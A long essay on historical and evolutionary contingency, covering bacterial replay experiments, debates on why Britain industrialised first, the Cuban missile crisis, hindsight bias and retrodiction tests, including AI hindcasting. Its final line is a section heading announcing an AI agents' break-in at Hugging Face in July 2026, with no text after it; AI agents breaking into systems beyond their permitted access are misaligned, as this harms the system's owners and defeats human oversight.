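Whether an outcome depends on earlier events is a separate question from whether it is predictable. A well-built row of dominoes falls the same way every time, even though the last domino falls only because the earlier ones did. Whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour is unpredictable, and it doesn't depend on what happened to the atom before. Evolution can resemble the dominoes. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) describes bacterial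 populations that repeatedly acquired the same mutations, even though some of these were useful only after particular earlier ones.

Lenski's twelve bacterial populations began almost identical, and more than 30 years later only one uses citrate. This is good evidence that similar starting points can lead to different outcomes, but on its own it cannot show whether the difference depended on anything earlier in that population's history.

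The replays are evidence that the trait depended on some earlier change that made it easier to evolve. They do not show whether that change could easily have failed to happen. Testing this would require replaying the first 20,000 generations many times from the ancestor. The change also did not guarantee that the trait would evolve. Of the 30 populations restarted from generation 30,500 or later, 26 had not evolved it when the experiment ended.

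The 2016 results show that both kinds of contingency vary with the environment. When selection for citrate use is strong, K-12 acquires the trait nearly every time, and Lenski's ancestral strain can acquire it without the mutations that built up in his flasks.

### Robust processes and actual sequences

Whether an outcome was contingent also depends on how we describe it. Blount gives an example from the American Civil War. In November 1861, after a battle at Belmont, Missouri, Ulysses S. Grant got up from a sofa on a riverboat moments before a musket ball hit the place where his head had been. If he had stayed, he could not have been elected president in 1868. Abraham Lincoln might still have won re-election in 1864, but not in quite the same way, because Grant had appointed the general whose capture of Atlanta helped Lincoln win.

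Kim Sterelny draws a similar distinction. He thinks the First World War resulted from a robust process, because Europe was so unstable that some other crisis would have started it if the assassination of Franz Ferdinand had not. Other outcomes can be explained only by the actual sequence of events. If a fleet loses because its admiral has a stroke at the critical moment, studying the ships and guns will not explain the defeat. Sterelny suggests that human history contains many such cases because chains of command give a few individuals so much influence.

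Farrell objects that an outcome can be robust without any robust process behind it. Suppose a cat is pushing a vase off a table just as someone bumps into the table and an earthquake strikes. The vase would still have fallen if any one of these had not happened. But no general process links them, and explaining the fall means describing three separate histories. Sterelny's test is whether the outcome would have happened anyway, and that test by itself cannot distinguish the vase's fall from the war.

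Her objection seems right about explanation, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the vase would have survived without the cat. For that purpose, three unrelated causes are as good as one general process, as long as all three were present.

The citrate experiments include an example of each of Sterelny's categories. In the weekly flasks with K-12, the bacteria were hungry and had a usable gene, so they were likely to evolve the trait, and it hardly matters which cell mutated first. In Lenski's population, we need to know the order of the mutations to understand why the trait appeared so late and in only one flask. Both explanations can be correct because they concern the same trait under different conditions.

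### Lizards as natural replays

Replays also happen outside the laboratory when related animals colonise similar places separately. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and colleagues compared *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. All four islands have short-legged species that live on twigs and long-legged species that live low on tree trunks and hunt on the ground. DNA showed that such types had mostly evolved separately on each island. The repetition is imperfect because Jamaica lacks two of the six types that biologists usually recognise.

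Gould dismissed this evidence because the lizards' history was too recent. He had originally said that a replay could start from any point, and excluding recent history made his claim much harder to test. He still had a good reason to exclude it, because the lizards on each island began with nearly the same body and many of the same genes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) concludes from many experiments and field studies that closely related populations often evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely the more their histories have diverged. Gould and Conway Morris may therefore both be right, but about replays that start at different distances from the present.

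### From flasks to deep history

Lenski's flasks have no predators, changing climates or asteroids. They show that chance mutations can make identical populations diverge even in identical environments. The impact that killed the dinosaurs was another kind of accident, and Gould thought mass extinctions had been especially important in determining which lineages survived. In this respect, life's history has probably been more contingent than evolution in the flasks.

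In another respect they may overstate it. A mutation so rare that only one of twelve flasks benefits from it may occur many times among all the bacteria on earth over millions of years. So an outcome can be unlikely in any one population but almost certain to happen somewhere.

The citrate users also evolved by reusing a gene they already had. We can infer little from their success about how easily life could evolve its first nervous system, or take any other improbable step on the way to intelligence. In *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past*, Currie discusses the wider problem of using present processes as a guide to past ones. Researchers have to start from what they can observe now, but some past processes were very different. At the end of the ice age, for example, lakes in North America burst through ice dams and carved out huge valleys, in floods that nobody would predict from watching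 ordinary rivers.

Experiments with bacteria, like the monkey studies behind Hrdy's hypothesis, can support a causal link, but they cannot show that the link operated in any particular Burgess Shale animal, whose DNA has not survived.

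## Why Britain industrialised first

In the second half of the eighteenth century, British manufacturers began to replace hand work with machines, starting with cotton spinning, and Britain became the first industrial economy. Historians have proposed many reasons why Britain industrialised before France. In 1977 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that Britain may have come first partly by chance, in which case nobody can infer the causes from the result. Historians cannot rerun the period to see how often Britain would come first, the way Lenski's team could restart its bacteria and count how often a trait appeared.

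### A race with one result

Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, the working paper behind that article, examined a common view that two inventions of the 1760s were decisive. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once, and Richard Arkwright's water frame used rollers and water power to spin stronger thread. An economist would want to compare many cases to learn what made such inventions likely and estimate how much each condition, such as high wages or good science, hastened them. But there is only one case, and even with a perfect estimate, luck would still play some part. Crafts compared the problem to a football match. Lowly Walsall knocked Arsenal out of the FA Cup 2–0 in the 1932–33 season, but that result did not show that Walsall was the better team.

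Crafts wanted historians to separate the question of why the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth century from the question of why it began in England, because the timing of a breakthrough can be much more predictable than its location. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in every decade from 1700 until the breakthrough, there was a 12 per cent chance that it would come in Britain and an 18 per cent chance that it would come in France. The chance that neither country succeeds within ten decades is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so a breakthrough before 1800 is almost certain. France is more likely to be first, but Britain still comes first 40 per cent of the time, so the location is not much more predictable than a coin toss.

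He also claimed that we can learn nothing from the result about the odds beforehand, which is slightly too strong. Britain's success favours a historian who gave it an 80 per cent chance over one who gave it 40 per cent, but only by a factor of two, although hindsight bias can make the evidence seem much stronger.

A stronger case for a British advantage needs other evidence, and some of that evidence favours France. According to figures Crafts took from the economist Walt Rostow, total output grew by 69 per cent in France and 67 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. France also granted more patents than Britain in the first half of the century, and French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s. Near misses like these are direct evidence about each country's odds of industrialising first, regardless of which one did.

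Crafts added that an early success could have raised the chance of later ones. If so, Britain's clear lead in 1790 does not show that in 1740 it was the country most likely to industrialise first.

Rostow objected in a 1978 comment, "No Random Walk". He had argued for some years that Britain stood out for how much inventive effort it made and how many entrepreneurs put inventions to use. The scale matters because luck tends to average out over many attempts. If Britain had a 40 per cent chance of beating France to each of 25 independent inventions, it would have only about a 15 per cent chance of beating France to most of them. Crafts replied in the same issue in *Entrepreneurship and a Probabilistic View of the British Industrial Revolution* (1978). His original paper already contains the answer that many of the later British inventions followed from the decisive ones and so were not independent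 attempts.

This answer works better for cotton than for the Industrial Revolution as a whole. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709 and Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine working by 1712, half a century before the jenny, so the jenny cannot have caused either. Crafts later gave Britain more credit. In *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?*, first published in 1995, he still treated the great inventions as shocks from outside the economy, but wrote that modern growth theorists would easily find more potential for growth in eighteenth-century Britain than in France. David Landes, who disliked explaining big changes by small events, was still debating the point with him that year in *Some further thoughts on accident in history*.

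### Wages, knowledge and colonies

Robert Allen, who summarises his argument in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), attributes Britain's lead to unusually high wages and unusually cheap energy. A trade boom had raised wages, and coal was plentiful. Machines that saved labour by using more capital and fuel were therefore profitable in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. This gave people a reason to invent them in Britain, but manufacturers in other countries had little reason to copy them until better versions appeared.

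Joel Mokyr puts more weight on what people knew and how they shared it. Craftsmen had always improved their methods by trial and error, but the improvements tended to run out because nobody understood why the methods worked. In Mokyr's account, scholars in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe came to publish their findings openly and expect them to be useful, and people who made things drew on those findings. Britain also had a great many skilled mechanics who could turn a design into a working machine.

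In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compares England with China's Yangzi Delta instead of with France. He argues that the two regions were about equally prosperous in 1750 and that both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. In his account, Britain escaped this shortage because it had accessible coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people grew most of the cotton and sugar. He estimates that replacing Britain's American cotton with home-grown wool in 1830 would have taken more than 20 million acres of pasture.

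The explanations overlap, since Allen also relies on coal and empire, and all three could be partly right. But they imply different things about particular people and prices, and historians can test those implications.

### Process tracing

Social scientists call this kind of testing process tracing. They ask what each step of an explanation implies about the case, and look for evidence of the steps as well as of the outcome. Two of their standard tests are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive. Suppose the probability of finding certain evidence is 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. Finding the evidence favours the hypothesis by a factor of only 1.9, but its absence counts against the hypothesis by a factor of 10. In a smoking-gun test, as with the crater in Mexico, finding the evidence matters far more than failing to find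 it.

Allen's explanation has to pass at least two hoop tests in cotton spinning. Labour must have been more expensive relative to machinery in Britain than in France, or the explanation can't account for why Britain came first. And if rising costs explain why the machines appeared when they did, as Allen argued in 2015, hand spinning should have become more expensive before the 1760s.

Plenty of general evidence shows that England was prosperous. Allen notes that wheat's share of the bread people ate rose from 20 per cent in 1688 to 62.5 per cent in 1764, and that English men were among the tallest in the world. But most rival explanations also allow for a prosperous England, so these facts help protect Allen's account from refutation but give little reason to prefer it.

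### What the spinners earned

Spinners were a harder test. By 1750 more than a million British women and children spun yarn, usually at home, and clothiers paid them by the pound. Allen took his figure for their wages from Craig Muldrew, who worked largely from pamphlets and other commentary. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, instead collected 2,554 observations of daily pay from account books, workhouse records and spinning schools. Most spinners earned about 3 or 4 pence a day, not the 8 pence that Allen had used, and their pay rose by only 0.3 per cent a year. For the same fibre and type of worker, wages in account books were about a third lower than outside commentators reported, so the commentators probably exaggerated.

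Allen replied that 8 pence was the wage for a full day's work. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time, which gives 3.2 pence, almost exactly what Humphries and Schneider found. He added that girls attended spinning schools because they could not yet spin, and that women on poor relief were likely to be slow. The new data also included only 60 observations for wool between 1570 and 1730, compared with 749 for the 1730s alone.

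Much of the argument then turned on how much cotton a woman could spin in a day.

| Basis of the estimate | Pounds of cotton per day |
|---|---|
| Allen's original assumption | 1.00 |
| Richard Guest's 1823 history, as Allen reads it | 0.92 |
| The same history, as Humphries and Schneider read it | 0.57 |
| A US government survey of hand and machine work, 1899 | 0.87 |
| Thomas Jefferson's records of enslaved spinners | 0.50 |
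| Humphries and Schneider's estimate from English records | 0.42 |

None of these figures is a good measurement of an English cotton spinner's output in 1760. Guest wrote some 60 years later and did not give his source. The American officials may have struggled to find anyone who still spun raw cotton by hand. Jefferson's spinners worked under compulsion, and he may have timed them over a short stretch and multiplied up the result.

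In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider avoided most of these problems by studying piece rates, the price paid for each pound spun. A clothier who pays by the pound spends the same whether the spinner takes one day or two, so a machine saves him money by lowering that price. After adding 1,726 new observations to their data, they found no jump in piece rates around 1760, and no significant trend over the whole period once they allowed for differences in source, worker and fibre. Allen had also dropped an earlier estimate of 12 pence a day for the early 1770s, which had put a peak in wages at about the time of the inventions. Even if that estimate had been right, the peak would have come after Hargreaves built the jenny.

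Allen's explanation of the timing therefore fails, or nearly fails, its hoop test. Some doubt remains because most of the piece rates are for wool and flax, while the new machines first spun cotton. Guest's figure for cotton in 1760 was 9 pence a pound, slightly above the 8 pence that Allen's assumptions imply, but one figure from an unknown source is not enough evidence that the price had been rising.

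Allen's explanation of why industrialisation began in Britain has held up better, though only because nobody has tested it as thoroughly. British spinners could earn very little and still cost more than French ones, and as Humphries and Schneider point out, a proper comparison needs records of what French spinners were paid. In 2011 Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese showed that if spinners kept working the same hours and produced more yarn, the jenny would have been profitable in both countries. Allen accepted that this was more realistic, revised his model to include related work such as carding and reeling, and again found that the jenny was profitable only in England. Whether it was profitable only in England seems to depend on details that the surviving records do not settle.

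Other cases count against the idea that industrialisation generally requires high wages. In the blog post *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) notes that Italians had mechanised the twisting of silk thread before 1700, and that Scotland industrialised at almost the same time as England although its wages were different.

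Historians have no letter in which Hargreaves explained that he built the jenny because spinners had become too expensive. Such a letter would be strong evidence for Allen's explanation. The historian Christine MacLeod found that few English patentees of the period said they aimed to save labour. This is weak evidence against Allen, because inventors had good reason not to mention that their machines might put people out of work. Humphries and Schneider suggest that the motive was instead to make better use of cheap child labour. Allen answers that a machine saves less when labour is cheaper, which is a fair objection because women and girls were already doing the spinning.

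### Testing the rival explanations

If coal and steam started the Industrial Revolution, they should have affected productivity early on. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, stresses how long steam took to make a significant difference, and the first cotton mills ran on water. Coal is therefore a better explanation of why growth continued than of how it began. Britain imported much of the American cotton because it already had machines to spin it, so the volume of imports in 1830 is partly a result of industrialisation. Pomeranz can accept both points, since he mainly asks why British growth did not run out of land and stop.

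Scholars all over Europe took part in the culture that Mokyr credits for the industrial revolution, and he has acknowledged that it is hard to see why it would set one off only in Britain. The supply of skilled mechanics could explain the difference, and it is easier to measure than a culture. *The Last Crusade*, a forum post about research by Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, describes France as having plenty of inventors but so few engineers that it had to bring them over from Britain. This shortage would explain why near misses in France led nowhere, although a French jenny might also have failed for reasons unrelated to the supply of mechanics.

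Crafts reviewed Allen's and Mokyr's books in *Explaining the first Industrial Revolution* (2010) and found both ideas promising but in need of more evidence. The later work on spinners has weakened Allen's case, but this does not necessarily strengthen Mokyr's.

### What comparison adds

Process tracing examines a single case, whereas comparing cases can show that a supposed cause was also present where the outcome did not occur. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued that the English upper classes had more surviving children than the poor and so spread their habits of work through the population. History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* objects that the upper classes also had higher birth rates in many other European countries and in China. Clark could answer that the pattern was stronger in England, or that it mattered only in combination with another factor, but he would need evidence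 for that further claim.

Comparison can also show that a condition was not necessary. *Transport or Other Domestic Reshufflings Didn’t Cause It*, a draft book chapter, cites Alexander Gerschenkron's finding that Germany, Italy and Russia industrialised with substitutes for conditions that had seemed essential in Britain. One such substitute was the big banks that Germany had by the 1870s.

There are too few countries to compare. Five conditions that may each be present or absent can occur in 32 combinations, but early industrial Europe included only a handful of countries, and several of them shared most of the conditions. Historians can nearly always find some feature that Britain had and the others lacked. As Crafts pointed out, some of those features may even have made Britain's success less likely.

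The later cases are also not independent of the first. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799. Belgium's rapid progress after that shows how a country could industrialise once British machines existed, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Belgium could have started alone. French manufacturers had to compete with an established British industry after decades of war, so their record in the nineteenth century is a poor guide to their chances in 1740.

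Comparing regions provides more cases. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda compared 41 English counties and found that the textile industry grew most between the 1760s and 1830s in counties that began with low wages and strong mechanical skills. Literacy and distance from coal did not help predict this growth. Kelly (2015) and his co-authors also compared industrial employment across 85 French departments in the late 1820s. The best predictor was the height of the population, which they used as a measure of human capability, but access to water power also mattered.

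The low wages seem to count against Allen's argument but may be consistent with it, because he compares Britain with other countries, and even a low-wage English county could have had high wages by French standards. Comparing counties cannot test the effect of anything the whole country shared, such as Parliament, the navy or the colonies. Counties also affected one another. Cheap yarn from Lancashire ruined hand spinners elsewhere, so the contrast between successful and unsuccessful counties is partly the result of a single event.

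### Why there, why then and why at all

The evidence is strongest on why the machines spread where they did, because historians can compare dozens of counties and French departments. The presence of skilled mechanics helps to explain the pattern. Historians can say much less about why the decisive inventions came from Britain and not France. Britain probably had some advantage, but French inventors' near misses suggest that it was not large, at least for the spinning jenny.

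The timing is harder to explain. People in both countries had been trying to spin by machine since the 1730s, so it is not surprising that somebody succeeded by 1800. But this does not explain why nobody had succeeded earlier, even though the jenny was simple enough for a carpenter of an earlier century to build. Allen offered a precise answer, but the evidence on spinners' pay counts against it.

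The hardest question is why sustained growth began at all, and the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics was largely about that question. Mokyr received half of it for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which firms invest in research and the successful ones take markets from established producers, until newer innovations displace them too. In their 1992 model, innovations arrive at random, at a rate that depends on how much research people do. This is close to how Crafts had described the eighteenth century.

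The award shows that economists take historical evidence seriously in studying growth. It does not settle whether narrative is a sound method, or why Britain industrialised before France. Economists can test Aghion and Howitt's mechanism on thousands of modern firms, but, as with the monkey studies behind Hrdy's hypothesis, they would need other evidence to show that it operated in eighteenth-century Lancashire.

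Historians disagree even about whether sustained growth was likely. Rostow thought that if Britain had not gone first, another country would probably have taken off before long, and that cotton would have been the leading industry there too. *The Rise of the West—or Not?* (2000) argues that nothing made industrialisation even probable in Europe, and that an accidental combination of events in the late seventeenth century set England on an unusual path. Mokyr has asked whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened at all without British leadership. Every country that industrialised later could learn from Britain, so we can't tell from their histories what would have happened without it.

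## The Cuban missile crisis and tests of historical judgement

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Historians now agree on most of what happened, but still disagree about how probable a nuclear war was. This question, like whether another country would have industrialised without Britain, is about a history that nobody observed. Psychologists have tested how people answer such questions and found that people can either overestimate or underestimate the probability of events that did not happen.

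### The crisis and what came out later

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent Cuba missiles that could reach much of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. Some of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. On 27 October Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

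Kennedy later put the chance of war at "between one out of three and even", according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had sat in the same meetings and read the same reports, but thought the chance of nuclear war might have been as low as 1 in 100.

Both of them lacked some important facts. At a conference in Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed that Soviet troops in Cuba had also had short-range tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invading force. Researchers later put the number of warheads at nearly 100. American planes had photographed a launcher that could fire such weapons, but nobody in Washington knew that the warheads had arrived. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, his troops might have landed within range of them.

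Gribkov also said that the Soviet commander in Cuba could have used nuclear weapons without asking Moscow. Documents published since then count against this. The defence minister never signed a draft order that would have given the commander that power, and during the crisis Moscow told the commander not to use nuclear weapons without permission. A nuclear response to an invasion was therefore less probable than Gribkov suggested, but it can't be ruled out, because Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the U-2 without Moscow's approval.

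The story of the submarine B-59 reached a wide audience ten years later, at another conference in Havana. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around B-59 to make it surface. The destroyers' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling on the submarine, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

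In popular versions of the story, Arkhipov casts the only vote against a launch. Orlov's account is less clear-cut, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave the order at all. In Arkhipov's own 1997 account, the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack.

Of the two disclosures, the one about B-59 weakens Bundy's low estimate more, because that estimate relied on both leaders being cautious and in control. The tactical warheads made an invasion more dangerous, but Kennedy could still avoid that danger by not invading, whereas B-59 was dangerous whatever he and Khrushchev decided. The submarine incident also attracted little notice at the time. Risi, Shah and colleagues, in *Predicting History* (2019), applied machine learning to digitised archives and found that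 many events historians later consider important drew little attention when they happened.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Anyone who judges the crisis today knows that it ended peacefully. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. He gave students at two Israeli universities a description, about 150 words long, of one of four events they were unlikely to know. The events were a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases.

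Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes for each event and assigned the students at random to five groups. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Each of the others read an extra sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, so three of these groups received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description. The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war from one of the two samples of students who judged it.

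| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with different combinations of events and students, which gave him 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase in the odds tended to be largest for outcomes that had looked improbable. Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

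This does not yet prove the students made a mistake, because an outcome can be informative. Fischhoff points out that someone who knew of four almost identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas had won, could reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing of another Gurkha victory.

In his other two experiments, he deals with this problem by asking questions that have a right answer. In the second, 80 students learned an outcome and then answered as they would have without knowing it. They still gave it 9.2 points more, on average, than students who had not known. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had learned an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Telling people to ignore the outcome therefore made little difference.

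People can also misremember their own forecasts. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had taken place.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderate effect. The failures are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures, but the bias itself has much wider support. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a clear but fairly modest effect.

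A historian of the missile crisis knows far more than a student who has read 150 words, but could easily make the same error. Fischhoff suggests that people fit a known outcome together with everything else they know about the event so quickly that they do not notice. Khrushchev's caution then looks like the obvious explanation for the peace, and the reasons to expect a war look less important than they did on 27 October.

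### Tetlock and Lebow on imagining a war

The obvious way to counter hindsight bias is to imagine in detail how things could have gone differently. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, tried this on professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, published in 2001. They first found that experts were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course if they believed strongly in a general law of politics or preferred settled explanations. For example, someone convinced that nuclear weapons make all leaders cautious has a reason to think that the 1962 crisis was never very dangerous.

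In the main experiment, the experts drew a curve showing how probable a peaceful end to the missile crisis had been on each date. They started from 29 October, when peace was certain, and worked backwards to 16 October. They also judged the probability of more violent endings, which had become impossible by 29 October. The crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so the two figures for any date should add up to 100 per cent.

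When the experts judged all the violent endings together, their answers came close to this. The probability of peace rose fairly steadily over the two weeks and the probability of violence fell. Tetlock and Lebow also divided the violent endings into narrower types, for instance by whether the fighting stayed local or spread and whether it was conventional or nuclear, and the experts gave a separate probability for each. These probabilities added up to much more than the experts gave to violence as a whole. With the probability of peace included, the total was well over 100 per cent.

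Suppose an expert thinks that, as of 20 October, the crisis had a 70 per cent chance of ending peacefully and a 30 per cent chance of ending violently (these figures are invented). Asked about six separate kinds of violent ending, the same expert might find each hard to dismiss and give it 10 per cent. The chance of violence is now 60 per cent and the total, including peace, is 130 per cent, although the expert has learned nothing new about 1962. Each description brings to mind reasons why that ending could have happened, and people rarely lower their other estimates to compensate.

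Tetlock and Lebow found the same pattern when they asked experts about the rise of Western power and how it might not have happened. The experts most open to alternatives were also the most likely to overestimate how probable those alternatives were. Such experts are less prone to see the past as inevitable, but a list of vivid possibilities can mislead them more.

Knowing the outcome makes it seem inevitable, but people also overestimate the probability of alternatives when they imagine them in detail. A total of 130 per cent means that at least one of the figures is wrong, but we can't tell which from the total alone. The lower figure for war could be too low, because people who judge all the violent endings together may forget some of the ways a war could have started. Before the B-59 story came out, for example, hardly anyone in the West could have included that incident.

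Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking the question both ways and adjusting the answers until they agree. This is sensible, but it can only make the answers consistent, and an expert could consistently put the chance of peace at 99 per cent or at 60.

### What one peaceful outcome can show

The absence of a nuclear war does little to settle whose estimate was right. Bundy's estimate implies a 99 per cent chance of peace, and Kennedy's implies a chance of between 50 and 67 per cent. By the law of likelihood, the peaceful ending favours Bundy's estimate by a factor of between 1.5 and 2. Fischhoff similarly argues that the absence of a nuclear war in the 1960s rules out only an estimate that war was 100 per cent certain in that decade.

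A longer record helps more, but it still doesn't distinguish well between low levels of risk. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 93 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only two, although the two risks imply very different chances of war in the future. It does count heavily against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year, which would have left only a 2 per cent chance of avoiding war for so long. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because a war that killed nearly everyone would have left few people to examine it.

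Near misses are more informative, since they show how often events reached a point from which a war could have started. But judging how close each one came to war still requires a story about what would have happened next. For B-59 to cause a nuclear war, the captain had to fire, the torpedo had to work and Kennedy had to reply with nuclear weapons. If the chances of these were 1 in 5, 9 in 10 and 1 in 3, the overall chance was 6 per cent, several times Bundy's estimate for the whole crisis. These figures are guesses too, and a vivid story like the submarine's tends to make people guess too high.

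It is also unclear how to interpret a near miss. If Arkhipov was on board by chance, luck helped prevent a disaster and might not next time. If Soviet procedure would have stopped the captain anyway, the incident is evidence that the safeguards worked. To decide between these readings, historians need to know what rules governed the torpedo and whether the officers followed them, but the surviving accounts disagree.

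### Predicting what the archives will show

Although nobody can check an estimate of how probable war was in 1962, historians can check a claim about what a closed file contains once somebody opens it. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), an *American Historical Review* article that Tetlock co-wrote, proposes that historians state such claims in advance, with a level of confidence, and compare them with the evidence when it appears. This makes a retrodiction much harder to adjust afterwards.

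They argue that historians already make retrodictions without saying so. One historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to matter in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew closer. He had no direct evidence for this, so he was in effect predicting what later records would show. British and American archives have since shown that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain has still not paid them.

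Of the four ways Gill and colleagues describe to make and test retrodictions, the easiest is to add some specific predictions to the end of an article, as Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did in a 2000 article on why the Soviet Union gave up the Cold War. A historian can also pre-register a project, which means publishing the predictions and the reasons for them before visiting the archive. Someone else can search existing books for predictions and check them against newer evidence, though authors have often worded their predictions so loosely that they can defend them whatever evidence turns up.

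The most ambitious method is a retrodiction tournament. The organisers collect documents that an archive has recently released, give the participants some background and ask them what the documents show. They record each person's answers, reasoning and confidence. Because everyone answers the same questions, the organisers can compare people and methods on a larger scale than the other approaches allow.

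Forecasters often score such answers by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 1985 one historian had given a 70 per cent chance that Soviet archives would reveal tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, and another had given 20 per cent. The archives did reveal them, so the first would score 0.3², or 0.09, and the second 0.8², or 0.64. One question is weak evidence of better judgement, because the first historian might have been an alarmist. Over a hundred questions, an alarmist would score badly on the dangers that turned out not to exist.

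Gill and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that history is too unpredictable for the tests to work, or that skill in one subject would not carry over to another. They reply that nobody knows yet whether this is true, and that the tests would help to find out. The second is that historians already revise their work when new evidence appears. Gill and colleagues reply that historians do this only rarely, and usually without examining why they went wrong. The third is that historians would be wary of being wrong in public. Gill and colleagues reply that historians already make these inferences and challenge each other's. This last reply seems too optimistic to me, because a bad score is much harder to explain away than a bad paragraph, and historians who have built careers on an interpretation have the most to lose.

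They also admit that some evidence will never appear, because wars destroy records and some people write little down. They therefore advise historians to choose subjects where new material is likely. Britain's National Archives, for example, releases many government files after 20 years, and researchers often know which files exist before they can read them.

Historians of the missile crisis could have predicted whether the warheads were in Cuba and what orders their commander had, and those predictions could have been scored against the archives. Predictions about what the captain of B-59 would have done without Arkhipov can't be scored, because no archive could contain the answer. A historian with a good record on archival questions deserves more trust on counterfactual ones, but nobody knows how much more, because the counterfactual answers can't be checked.

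### Results so far

In Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournaments, experts who interpreted everything through one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas did slightly better. Gill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same would be true of predictions about the past. The missile crisis experiment suggests one reason for doubt, since openness to many possibilities led experts to give the alternatives too much probability.

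A pilot project with the same name as the article set out to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and government debt, some of them in tournaments. Neither the article nor Penn State's description of the project, *Predicting the Past*, reports any results. So far, no published evidence shows that historians can predict the contents of archives well, or that practice would improve their predictions.

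Researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI systems. *Hindcast* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model prediction-market questions whose answers are now known, and lets it search only an archive of Reddit posts frozen at an earlier date. This keeps the outcome out of the search results, whereas Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcomes they knew. A model may still have learned the outcome in training, so the test has to use questions that were settled after the model's release.

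An OpenAI model has also had one striking success with an actual archive. In November 2026 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries reported that he had shown the model drawings from an anonymous sketchbook of 1808, whose author he had been trying to identify for years. According to *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, the model named Louis de Rohan-Chabot, a French aristocrat in the British army, and suggested checking a travel diary held on microfilm in Cleveland. The handwriting matched, and in one entry the writer mentioned drawing a fort that also appears in the sketchbook. This was a proper retrodiction, because Humphries had not yet seen the diary. But the report gives no level of confidence for the answer, and a single success that made the news is weak evidence of how often such answers are wrong.

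## The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

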